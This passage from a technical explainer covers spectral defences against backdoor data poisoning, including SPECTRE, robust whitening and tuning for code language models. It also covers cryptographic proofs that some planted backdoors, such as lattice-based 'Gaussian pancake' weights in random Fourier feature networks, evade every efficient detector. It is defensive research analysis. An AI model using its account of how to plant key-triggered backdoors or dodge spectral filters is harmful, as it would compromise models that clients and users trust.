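If *k*, the number of directions kept in the projection, is too small, the projection may discard the direction that contains the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data are far from Gaussian, and the robust estimate fails. Detecting one attack required *k* to be at most about 55, while detecting another required at least 85. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one for which the whole class looks most unusual compared with the examples that remain after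 filtering. Across the experiments, this removed 98.2 per cent of the poison on average, compared with 98.6 per cent for the best value chosen with hindsight. With *k* fixed at 20, the average was 76.5 per cent, and in the worst case the method removed no poison.

### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, a defender still has to rank the examples. The 2018 score uses only the top direction, while the squared length of the whitened vector counts all directions equally. Hayase and colleagues found that each score can fail. In a test with 500 poisoned images and one trigger pixel, the poisoned images varied so much that the top direction was about 36 degrees away from the gap between the means. Ranking by that direction left 118 poisoned images in the data, and ranking by length left 3. In a test with 62 poisoned images and three trigger pixels, the poisoned images stood out in only one direction,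 but the length also included variation from many uninformative directions. Ranking by length left 22 poisoned images, and ranking by the top direction left 5.

SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score. For a whitened representation *h*, the score is

$$\tau=\frac{h^{\top}Qh}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\Sigma-I}{\lambda-1}\right).$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the whitened data, λ is its largest eigenvalue, *I* is the identity matrix, and Tr(*Q*) is the trace of *Q*. The score is a weighted average of the squared distances along all the eigenvectors. Directions with more variance than normal receive more weight, and α controls how much more. At α = 0, every direction counts equally, so the score is the squared length divided by *k*. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts.

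Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout, which gives the top direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for a direction with normal variance. In the two cases above, the entropy score left 0 and 5 poisoned images, matching or beating both alternatives. The name comes from an entropy term in the optimisation problem that *Q* solves, and the method does not involve quantum computing.

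### What the experiments found

In the comparison, both algorithms removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. The table shows some of the results for trucks labelled as deer.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Removed by 2018 test | Attack success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
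| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

For this pair of categories, SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in the twelve runs with at least 62 correctly labelled poisoned images. With only 15 poisoned images, it found none in any of the attacks, but 15 were too few to create a working backdoor, and the attacks succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time.

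Poisoned images were harder to filter out for other pairs of classes. When Hayase and colleagues labelled aeroplanes as trucks and used three pixels for the trigger, SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 poisoned images, but the backdoor still worked 58 per cent of the time. With dogs labelled as cats and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed only one, and the attack's success rate rose from 53 per cent before filtering to 67 per cent after. The 2018 algorithm also failed to stop this attack, removing six images and leaving a success rate of 52 per cent.

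The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from the robust estimate by comparing the full method with one version that skipped whitening and another that whitened with the ordinary covariance of all the examples. With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the version without whitening removed none, ordinary whitening removed 51, and the full method removed 124. With 500 images poisoned with a wave pattern, the three versions removed 19, 421 and 493, respectively. Ordinary whitening often helped, and against some correctly labelled poison it was as good as the full method. But with 125 images and two different wave patterns, it removed none, while the full method removed 124.

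### Why ordinary whitening can fail

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved a guarantee for SPECTRE in a simplified setting. They assume that clean and poisoned representations follow two Gaussian distributions, and that the poisoned group varies less than the clean one in every direction. Let ρ be the length of the gap after whitening with the true clean covariance, and let ξ < 1 be a limit on the poisoned group's variance, also after whitening. For any chosen whole number *m*, if

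$$\rho\ \ge\ c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε<sup>m</sup>, with a probability of at least 9 in 10. The constants depend only on *m*, so a cleaner result may require a larger gap.

The 2018 lemma compares the gap with the largest variance in any direction, while this theorem compares it with the clean variance along the gap. In the loan example, the wide spread of the first coordinate would raise the gap required for the plain test but not for SPECTRE. The theorem's required gap also grows much more slowly as the poison gets rarer. If the poisoned share falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the theorem's gap grows by a factor of at most 1.5, while the lemma's grows about sevenfold. Some of this advantage comes from assuming Gaussian data, since the lemma allows any distribution with limited variance.

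The theorem also requires far more examples than the experiments had. The required number grows at least as fast as d²/ε³, where d is the number of coordinates and ε is the poisoned fraction. For 20 coordinates and 5 per cent poison, d²/ε³ is 3.2 million. The theorem's logarithmic factors would raise this figure, and its unspecified constant could change it in either direction. The theorem helps explain why robust whitening works, but it does not guarantee the results for a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images.

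Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee needs the robust estimate, using a counterexample that extends the loan example to many dimensions. They place all the poison at one point, in a direction where the clean data vary very little, and let the clean data vary widely in every other direction. Without whitening, the top eigenvector becomes almost perpendicular to the poison. The poisoned examples then project close to the clean average, so the filter removes clean examples instead and the poisoned share rises.

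Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives every direction the same variance, so the top eigenvector is effectively random. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the poison. The filter therefore fails even when the gap is large enough for SPECTRE to work.

The argument concerns a score based on the top direction alone, so it does not contradict the experiments in which ordinary whitening helped. In those experiments, the defender first reduced the data to fewer dimensions and then used the entropy score. The loan example suggests why this could work. After ordinary whitening, no direction has unusual variance, but the poisoned applications have a squared length of 3.3, compared with at most 2.1 for the clean ones. In high dimensions, random variation in the clean vectors can hide this difference in length.

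A good filter may still fail if training continues indefinitely. Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They applied SPECTRE to summaries from each participant, with 3 per cent of participants malicious. Over 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten digits, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100 per cent, because the model gradually learned the backdoor from the small amount of poison that SPECTRE missed in each round. The other existing defences they tested failed sooner.

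### Settings the defender has to choose

Like the 2018 algorithm, SPECTRE needs an upper limit on the share of examples that are poisoned. It uses this limit both to compute the robust estimate and to decide how many examples to remove. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, removing more than the true number of poisoned images made little difference to how many poisoned images SPECTRE found. An overestimate is therefore less worrying at the removal step, but this result doesn't show how the robust estimate would behave if the defender were badly wrong about the share.

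Whether the test finds poisoned examples also depends on which layer is inspected. Hayase and colleagues suspect that SPECTRE failed on some pairs of categories because the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they inspected. An earlier layer might show the difference, but networks tend to amplify the trigger's signal in later layers, and this amplification makes the trigger visible.

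Le and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for models that process program code. Their models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the attack made them describe any function with a trigger as safely loaded from disk. The researchers tried three kinds of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. They tested 28 versions of the filter on each of these nine attacks, for a total of 252 combinations. The versions used between 1 and 50 eigenvectors, took representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed either 10 or 15 per cent of the data.

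Earlier studies of code models usually used ten eigenvectors and removed 1.5 times the poisoned share of the training data. In five of the six scenarios where these defaults were suboptimal, other settings lowered the attack's success rate. In the sixth, both the default and the alternative settings stopped the attack completely, but the quality of the model's descriptions differed.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | Attack success with default settings | Attack success with best settings |
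|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Randomly varied, 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Randomly varied, 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adapted to each program, 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The cut from 100 to 4.29 per cent shows that a spectral test can fail even when the signal is present. Tuning does not always work, since none of the 28 versions in the next row stopped the attack with twice as much poison. Le and colleagues also chose the best settings with hindsight, by retraining a model after each filter and measuring its response to the attacker's trigger, which a real defender does not know.

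The number of eigenvectors had a large effect at the lowest poisoning rate, 1 per cent. Attacks succeeded on average 98 per cent of the time when the filter used one to three eigenvectors, and 11 per cent when it used ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, since a small poisoned group adds little variance and its direction may rank well below the top eigenvector. At higher rates, using fewer eigenvectors did slightly better. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time with fewer eigenvectors and 82 per cent with more, and at 10 per cent the figures were 90 and 92 per cent. Le and colleagues recommend fewer eigenvectors for heavier poisoning, but the evidence for this is weak because the margins of error for these averages overlap heavily.

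CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and randomly varied triggers, while CodeT5's worked better against triggers adapted to each program. With CodeBERT, the poisoned programs that the filter missed were longer on average than those it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter. Ordinary properties of code, such as its length, may therefore affect the ranking differently depending on the model.

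### Why recall is a poor guide to protection

Many studies judge a filter by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes. Measuring recall takes much less computation than retraining a model after every filter and testing the attack again. But in Le and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between recall and actual protection was only 0.31 across all combinations, and close to zero at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 per cent. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the filters in the same order, and 0 means that they have no consistent relationship.

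A filter with high recall can still leave enough poisoned examples for an attack to work, because recall measures only the fraction removed. Suppose a set of 10,000 programs contains 1,000 poisoned ones. A filter with 90 per cent recall leaves 100 of them, about as many as an attacker would add at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. In the study, every attack worked 100 per cent of the time at that rate without a filter.

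The share of the remaining examples that are clean, known as the negative predictive value, was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.76 with protection. Small differences in this measure could still be misleading, because the amount of poison that a model can tolerate depends on the trigger. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the best filter for the fixed trigger left data that were 99.83 per cent clean, and the attack still worked 28 per cent of the time. For the trigger adapted to each program, the remaining data were slightly less clean, at 99.67 per cent, but the attack failed completely.

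### Results on language models

Le and colleagues also tried the filter on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. With 1 per cent poison, increasing the number of eigenvectors from 10 to 50 cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 50 per cent for one kind of trigger and from 25 to 12.5 per cent for another. The fixed trigger worked every time with either setting, which is surprising if one expects the simplest trigger to be the easiest to find. This result also limits how far the findings for CodeBERT carry over to newer models.

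*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* suggests that the test can miss poisoned code because representations of code are more diverse than those of images, so the backdoor's signal may not concentrate in a single direction. Variation among clean examples can also come to dominate the top direction during training. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a study of a language model that reasons in hidden vectors, a spectral detector's AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.587 when the top singular vector began to reflect the structure of the clean classes.

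### What a defender can do without knowing the attack

A defender can use robust whitening without knowing the trigger or having any verified clean examples. It deals with a common cause of failure, and it did much better than the plain test in most of Hayase and colleagues' experiments. It still needs an upper limit on the poisoned share, a class large enough for a stable estimate, and a layer in which the poison differs from the clean data.

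SPECTRE can also choose which class to filter by computing entropy scores for every class and selecting the one with the highest average. This picked the right class in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. But it selects a class even when the data are clean, so its selection is not evidence of poisoning. Clustering has the same weakness. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* notes that an algorithm set to divide a class into two clusters will do so even if every image is clean. The paper's method therefore ignores the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35 per cent of the class, which reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them.

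If the share of poisoned examples is unknown, removing more data may be a reasonable precaution. In the code-model study, removing 15 per cent instead of 10 per cent lowered the average attack success rate from 78 to 67 per cent. The models' BLEU score, which measures how closely their descriptions match human-written ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 18.4 to 18.2. Performance could fall further on tasks in which rare examples matter more.

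Le and colleagues also suggest a rough way to tell heavy poisoning from light. If the defender's test data come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a backdoored model scores unusually well on them because it has also learned the attacker's answers. The BLEU score rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, but stayed between 17.4 and 19.5 at 1 per cent. A score far above the published results may therefore indicate heavy poisoning. If the score does not jump, they advise using the settings for light poisoning, with many eigenvectors. A normal score does not rule out a backdoor, since all their attacks worked perfectly at 1 per cent.

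A defender can also combine methods that detect different signs of a backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) notes that some defences for language models assume separable representations, while others assume the defender can reconstruct the trigger or that the backdoor occupies a limited part of the network. An attack that leaves no clear spectral signature may still violate one of the other assumptions.

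Defenders can't easily check whether the filter has worked, because calculating recall and negative predictive value requires knowing which examples are poisoned, and measuring the attack's success rate requires the trigger. High accuracy on clean data doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In Hayase and colleagues' pixel and wave-pattern experiments, the retrained networks classified about 93 per cent of clean test images correctly whether or not the backdoor had survived.

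## What does it mean to prove that a backdoor cannot be detected?

One test may catch a backdoor that another misses. For example, SPECTRE detected the wave-pattern attack, which the 2018 algorithm missed. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable therefore has to cover every computationally feasible test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

Goldwasser and colleagues took their definition from cryptography because earlier papers had used the word "undetectable" loosely. For example, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin claimed that their handcrafted backdoors introduce no artifacts, but their evidence was that the backdoors evaded the defences that existed then.

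### The detection game

The definition uses a game between a referee and a distinguisher, which can be any algorithm. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee trains a model with the honest algorithm. On tails, the referee uses the attacker's algorithm, which produces a model and a secret key. The referee gives the distinguisher only the model, and the distinguisher outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest".

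Whoever designs the distinguisher is allowed to know both training algorithms in full, so the attacker gains nothing by keeping the method secret. Only the key and the result of the coin toss stay hidden.

If *h* is an honest model and *h̃* a backdoored one, the advantage of a distinguisher *A* is

$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big| .$$

Suppose a spectral test flags 30 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of honestly trained ones. Its advantage is 0.2, and it wins the game 60 per cent of the time. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its advantage is 0 and it wins only half the time, no better than random guessing.

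A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on, for every fixed power of *n*.

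Under this definition, an undetectable backdoor must leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, because a noticeable drop would reveal it. Similarly, suppose an honest training algorithm always produced models without adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor in that algorithm would give attackers a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

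### What a tester can see and compute

A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of access, in which the tester sees only summary statistics such as the average error. The bank in their example has roughly this kind of access if it only measures accuracy on old loan applications.

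"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves black-box undetectability for a backdoor that an attacker can add to any classifier. The attacker places a hidden check beside the ordinary network, and the check takes over the output when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce such a signature, so no efficient tester can find an input on which the original and altered models differ. But a tester who reads the weights may well find the signature check. Spectral tests use the weights or the representations, so a black-box proof gives no reason to think they would fail.

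Undetectability also depends on how much computing the tester can do. For example, there may be no efficient test that distinguishes an encrypted file from random noise, but someone with unlimited time could try every key until readable text appeared. Similarly, the weights of a network with a computationally undetectable backdoor may contain evidence of it, but no efficient algorithm can use that evidence to detect the backdoor.

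A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distributions of honest and backdoored models are very close in total variation distance. This distance equals the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have, however long it runs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it is small for their backdoors in deep networks, even when the distinguisher has all the weights.

| Backdoor | What the tester sees | Limit on computing | What undetectability relies on |
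|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any classifier | Answers to queries | Polynomial time | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Polynomial time | Hard lattice problems, by way of CLWE |
| Network with one random hidden layer of ReLU units | All weights and the training data | Polynomial time | The planted clique conjecture, by way of sparse PCA |
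| Deep networks with a tampered first layer | All weights | None | No hardness assumption |

CLWE is the problem of distinguishing ordinary Gaussian data from data with a periodic pattern in one secret direction. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction of extra variance that involves only a few coordinates. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

### From random numbers to finished models

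The two white-box proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues share a general argument. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training and otherwise trains the model as the client asked. If no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, none can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone had an efficient test *A* with an advantage of 0.2 on finished models. They could use it to examine a batch of random numbers of unknown origin:

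1. Run the honest training algorithm on the client's data, using the batch as the training randomness.
2. Apply *A* to the resulting model.
3. Give the same answer for the batch that *A* gives for the model.

If the attacker did not tamper with the random numbers, step 1 produces an honestly trained model. If the attacker did, it produces a backdoored model drawn from exactly the same distribution as the attacker's. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two kinds of numbers with an advantage of 0.2. It is efficient because it takes only one training run and one run of *A*. But if the assumption about the random numbers is true, no efficient procedure can do this, so *A* cannot exist.

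Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It still works if the tester sees the random numbers and the training data as well as the model, since the person running the procedure has all three. It also works for any efficient way of training the later layers. For random Fourier features, this includes methods designed to make the output layer robust to adversarial examples.

The rest of the training must be honest, however. If the attacker used the key again to adjust the output weights, step 1 would no longer reproduce the attacker's model, and the argument would fail. Training must also be efficient, because otherwise the combined procedure would be too slow to contradict the assumption. Statistical undetectability does not require efficient training, since applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them.

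The reduction shows only that the model looks honestly trained. An attacker who did not change the random numbers would also produce an undetectable model, but one without a backdoor. The difficult part of each construction is finding a distribution that looks random and still gives the person with the key control over the output.

### Why this rules out spectral tests

The argument applies to spectral tests as long as they are efficient. For a class of 5,000 representations with 4,096 coordinates each, computing the covariance matrix in the obvious way takes about 84 billion multiplications. Finding all its eigenvectors takes a small multiple of 69 billion more. An ordinary computer can do both in minutes at most, and the number of multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the number of coordinates.

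Against a provably undetectable backdoor, any efficient detector would have an AUC within a negligible distance of 0.5, the value for guessing. This holds regardless of the choice of layer, the number of eigenvectors or the use of whitening, and even if the detector is trained on thousands of sample models. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a spectral test that did noticeably better would give an efficient way to solve lattice problems or find planted cliques.

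The 2018 algorithm also fails against tampered random numbers for a simpler reason that requires no hardness assumption. Every training example is genuine, so the poisoned share ε is 0 and the term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ disappears from the covariance formula. Only the examples' natural variation remains, and every image the algorithm deletes is clean.

The procedure's last step is to retrain the network from fresh random weights. If the client drew these weights honestly, the new network would not contain the attacker's backdoor, but the client could have achieved this without deleting anything. If the attacker supplied the new random numbers too, the backdoor could return.

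### The trace that Tran and colleagues expected

Tran and colleagues expected that anyone designing an undetectable attack would first have to deal with spectral signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because it uses no poisoned examples that could leave a signature, and the first layer, where the key is hidden, keeps its random weights throughout. The reduction then shows that any pattern an efficient test finds in backdoored models must appear almost equally often in honest ones.

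This does not undermine the evidence about data poisoning. A poisoned data set differs from a clean one before training begins, and the defender can inspect the altered examples. Extending the reduction to this case would require a poisoned data set that no efficient algorithm could tell from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim to have one, and they write that the spectral defences suggest that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable".

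That may be too optimistic about existing defences, since SPECTRE removed only one of 125 poisoned images in one of Hayase and colleagues' experiments. But defeating two filters does not make an attack undetectable under the definition, because another efficient test might still find it.

### Limits of the proofs

The definition compares the attacker's algorithm with one particular honest algorithm. If the bank ordered a deep network and received a random Fourier feature model, the proof would be of little use to the attacker, because the bank could see at once that it had the wrong kind of model. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors escape every efficient test. A detector that misses those may still catch many others, so their summary that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad as a statement about all backdoors.

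The distinguisher in the game also never sees an input with a trigger, so the guarantee does not cover testers who have one. The attacker activates the white-box backdoors by adding the key itself to the input, so a bank that obtained the same application before and after the change could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as *n* grows but not how much computation it takes to detect a backdoor in a network of a particular size. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice the inputs must have more than *n* coordinates, or at least more than *n* bits. A loan application with five short fields may be too small for the proof to offer the attacker much protection.

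For random ReLU networks, the proof also allows a larger advantage than the strict definition does. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the advantage tends to zero as the problem grows, but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It could shrink as slowly as 1/log *n*, for instance. A small advantage is of little use to someone with a single model, but a tester with many models from the same supplier could combine the results. If a test had an advantage of 0.01 on each, roughly 10,000 independently trained models would be enough to tell whether the supplier was planting backdoors in all of them. If the advantage were negligible, no polynomial number of models would be enough. But the proof only sets an upper limit on the advantage, and doesn't show that a test with even this small advantage exists.

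### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

Computational undetectability is only as secure as the assumption behind it. For random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, has no polynomial-time algorithm that works for every lattice, even on a quantum computer. The first problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the second is to find a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. In both, an answer may be off by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. The assumption has to cover quantum computers because the reduction uses one to turn an efficient backdoor detector into an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems.

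The ReLU proof relies on the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph of *n* points, each pair is linked with probability one half. Someone may then have secretly linked every pair in a small group of points. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether this was done if the group is much smaller than √*n*.

Two well-known hardness hypotheses, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, don't matter to these proofs because they concern problems that computers can already solve in polynomial time. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* describes the 3SUM problem as deciding whether three sets of integers contain numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a* + *b* = *c*. The 3SUM hypothesis is that this takes essentially *n*² steps for sets of *n* integers. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis is that finding the shortest route between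 every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes essentially *n*³ steps.

Refuting the 3SUM or shortest-paths hypothesis would not affect the proofs of undetectability, because neither white-box proof uses these hypotheses. An algorithm with a slightly smaller exponent, such as 1.99 instead of 2 for 3SUM, would be enough to refute one of them. Refuting the lattice or planted clique assumption would require a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem assumed to have none.

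OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on 26 October, comes closer. The hypothesis was that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. The new algorithm takes subexponential but not polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Other researchers have used the result to attack some lattice problems in slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers, but this does not refute an assumption about polynomial time either.

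On 30 November, Anthropic published the most relevant result, a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for certain structured lattices. These have extra algebraic regularity, which makes cryptography based on them faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the work in advance, gives the running time as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> when the number of structured components is fixed. This quasi-polynomial time is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. At *n* = 1,024, for example, *n*³ is 2<sup>30</sup>, *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup> is 2<sup>100</sup> and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 2<sup>1024</sup>. Because of its constants, the actual algorithm needs far more operations than this example suggests. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be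 far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards.

The attack does not break the assumption behind the random Fourier features proof, because that assumption concerns arbitrary lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up exploits the special structure and appears only at sizes much larger than the standards use. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other findings in its report strengthen the theory behind cryptography based on them. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also described the general problems as "apparently still standing", though he wrote this before the paper came out.

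In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods or named the algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that, according to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The main standards use structured lattices, and a practical attack on lattices in general should also work on structured ones, so the companies' statement suggests that the undisclosed weaknesses lie elsewhere.

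The planted clique conjecture also appears to stand, but the only evidence is that nobody has announced a refutation. The conjecture only rules out polynomial-time algorithms, and a quasi-polynomial one is already known. A tester can search for a hidden group by checking every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ *n* points, which takes *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> steps.

Both assumptions therefore still stand, but the lattice assumption deserves less confidence than it did a year ago. CIRG expects improvements to the attack on structured lattices, and nobody can rule out an extension to general ones. A quasi-polynomial attack on all lattices would not contradict the assumption as Goldwasser and colleagues state it, but it could make detection feasible for models of realistic size. A polynomial-time attack would remove the guarantee, although someone would still have to turn the attack into a working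 test.

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoors would remain undetectable even then, because the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues use cryptographic assumptions for a different claim, that nobody without the key can efficiently find the adversarial examples the backdoor provides.

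## Why does the covariance not reveal the backdoor in random Fourier features?

An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights of a random Fourier features network from a Gaussian distribution. A dishonest trainer draws them so that they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Spectral tests detect directions with unusual variance, but the layers change the variance far too little for a test to measure. A histogram of the weights along the secret direction would show the layers, but a tester would have to know that direction to plot it.

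### The classifier

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by measuring its similarity to the training examples. The network passes the input through *m* random cosine waves and adds up the results:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here *x* is an input with *d* coordinates, such as a loan application. Each *g<sub>i</sub>* is a vector of *d* random Gaussian weights, and each *b<sub>i</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *x*⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the total, so a positive total might mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse".

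Training adjusts only the output weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, while the vectors *g<sub>i</sub>* keep their random starting values.

### What the theorem gives the attacker

In Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, the attacker changes only the distribution of the vectors *g<sub>i</sub>*, and the key is a vector *s* that reverses the classification when added to an input. The key can be small. For any fixed ε > 0, some version of the backdoor changes about *d*<sup>ε</sup> of the *d* coordinates and moves the input by about *d*<sup>ε</sup>. Adversarial examples that nobody planted typically require a distance of about √*d*.

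The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the lattice assumption from the previous section holds. The theorem also requires that the total inside the trained classifier's sgn not be extremely close to zero for any valid input, because small errors in the cosines could otherwise decide the sign. If this condition fails for some inputs, the key still works on the others. An attacker could probably flip the classifier's output on the exceptions anyway, since standard methods for finding adversarial examples work well so near the boundary.

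### How the key reverses the cosines

The number inside each cosine is measured in turns around a circle. Adding a whole number of turns leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding a whole number plus a half reverses its sign.

Snoogle's vectors have a hidden pattern in which the inner product ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half for every *i*. Adding *s* to an input therefore flips the sign of every cosine.

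Suppose a network has three waves with output weights 1, 2 and 1, and their cosines for a loan application are 0.8, −0.9 and 0.3. The weighted sum is −0.7, so the network rejects the application. The key adds 1.5, −0.5 and 2.5 turns to the three waves, which changes the sign of each cosine. The weighted sum becomes 0.7, and the network approves the application.

Reversing the sign of every term reverses the sign of the total, whatever the output weights are. Snoogle therefore does not need to tamper with the output layer or know its weights when choosing the key. If the vectors were drawn honestly, adding *s* would shift each wave by an unrelated amount, so the changes would have no common direction.

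### Gaussian pancakes

If we plot each vector *g<sub>i</sub>* as a point in *d*-dimensional space, the honest points form a round cloud. Snoogle's points lie close to a stack of evenly spaced planes perpendicular to the key, and within each plane they spread out as an ordinary Gaussian. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes", and *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) describes it as a "backdoored" Gaussian.

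The pattern comes from continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). CLWE is a variant of learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography is based. Solving LWE means finding a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations. Each equation is slightly wrong and gives only the remainder after division by some number *q*.

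In CLWE, the secret is a direction *w*. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector *y* and a number

$$z=\gamma\langle y,w\rangle+\text{noise}\pmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which *z* is simply a random number between 0 and 1. The vectors whose *z* is close to any one value, such as 0 or one half, lie in layers, so the pancakes are a version of CLWE without the second number. The constant γ sets how closely the layers are packed, and the amount of noise sets their thickness.

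### A variance that is almost exactly right

Suppose a variable takes only whole-number values *k*, with probabilities proportional to the standard Gaussian density at *k*, and so to exp(−*k*²/2). It equals 0 with probability 0.399, 1 or −1 with probability 0.242 each, and 2 or −2 with probability 0.054 each. Its mean is 0, the same as the standard Gaussian's, and its variance is 0.9999998, compared with the Gaussian's 1.

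The two variances are nearly equal because each is an average of squares weighted by the same bell curve. The Gaussian's average is the area under a smooth curve, while the average for the whole numbers is the sum of that curve's heights at evenly spaced points. Summing heights is a standard way to estimate an area, and the error is tiny for a curve this smooth.

The error also shrinks extremely fast as the points move closer together. If the spacing is *a* standard deviations, the variance differs from 1 by roughly

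$$2\Big(\frac{2\pi}{a}\Big)^2 e^{-2\pi^2/a^2}.$$

The table applies this to three spacings. Estimating a variance from *N* samples gives a typical error of √(2/*N*), and the last column shows how many samples it takes for this error to be as small as the difference.

| Spacing, in standard deviations | Difference in variance | Samples needed in the secret direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | about 100 |
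| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 45 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻³² | about 10⁶⁴ |

Each hidden unit provides one sample, so even at a spacing of 1 the network would need trillions of units. Snoogle's layers lie halfway between the whole numbers, but this only makes the variance too large instead of too small, by the same tiny amount.

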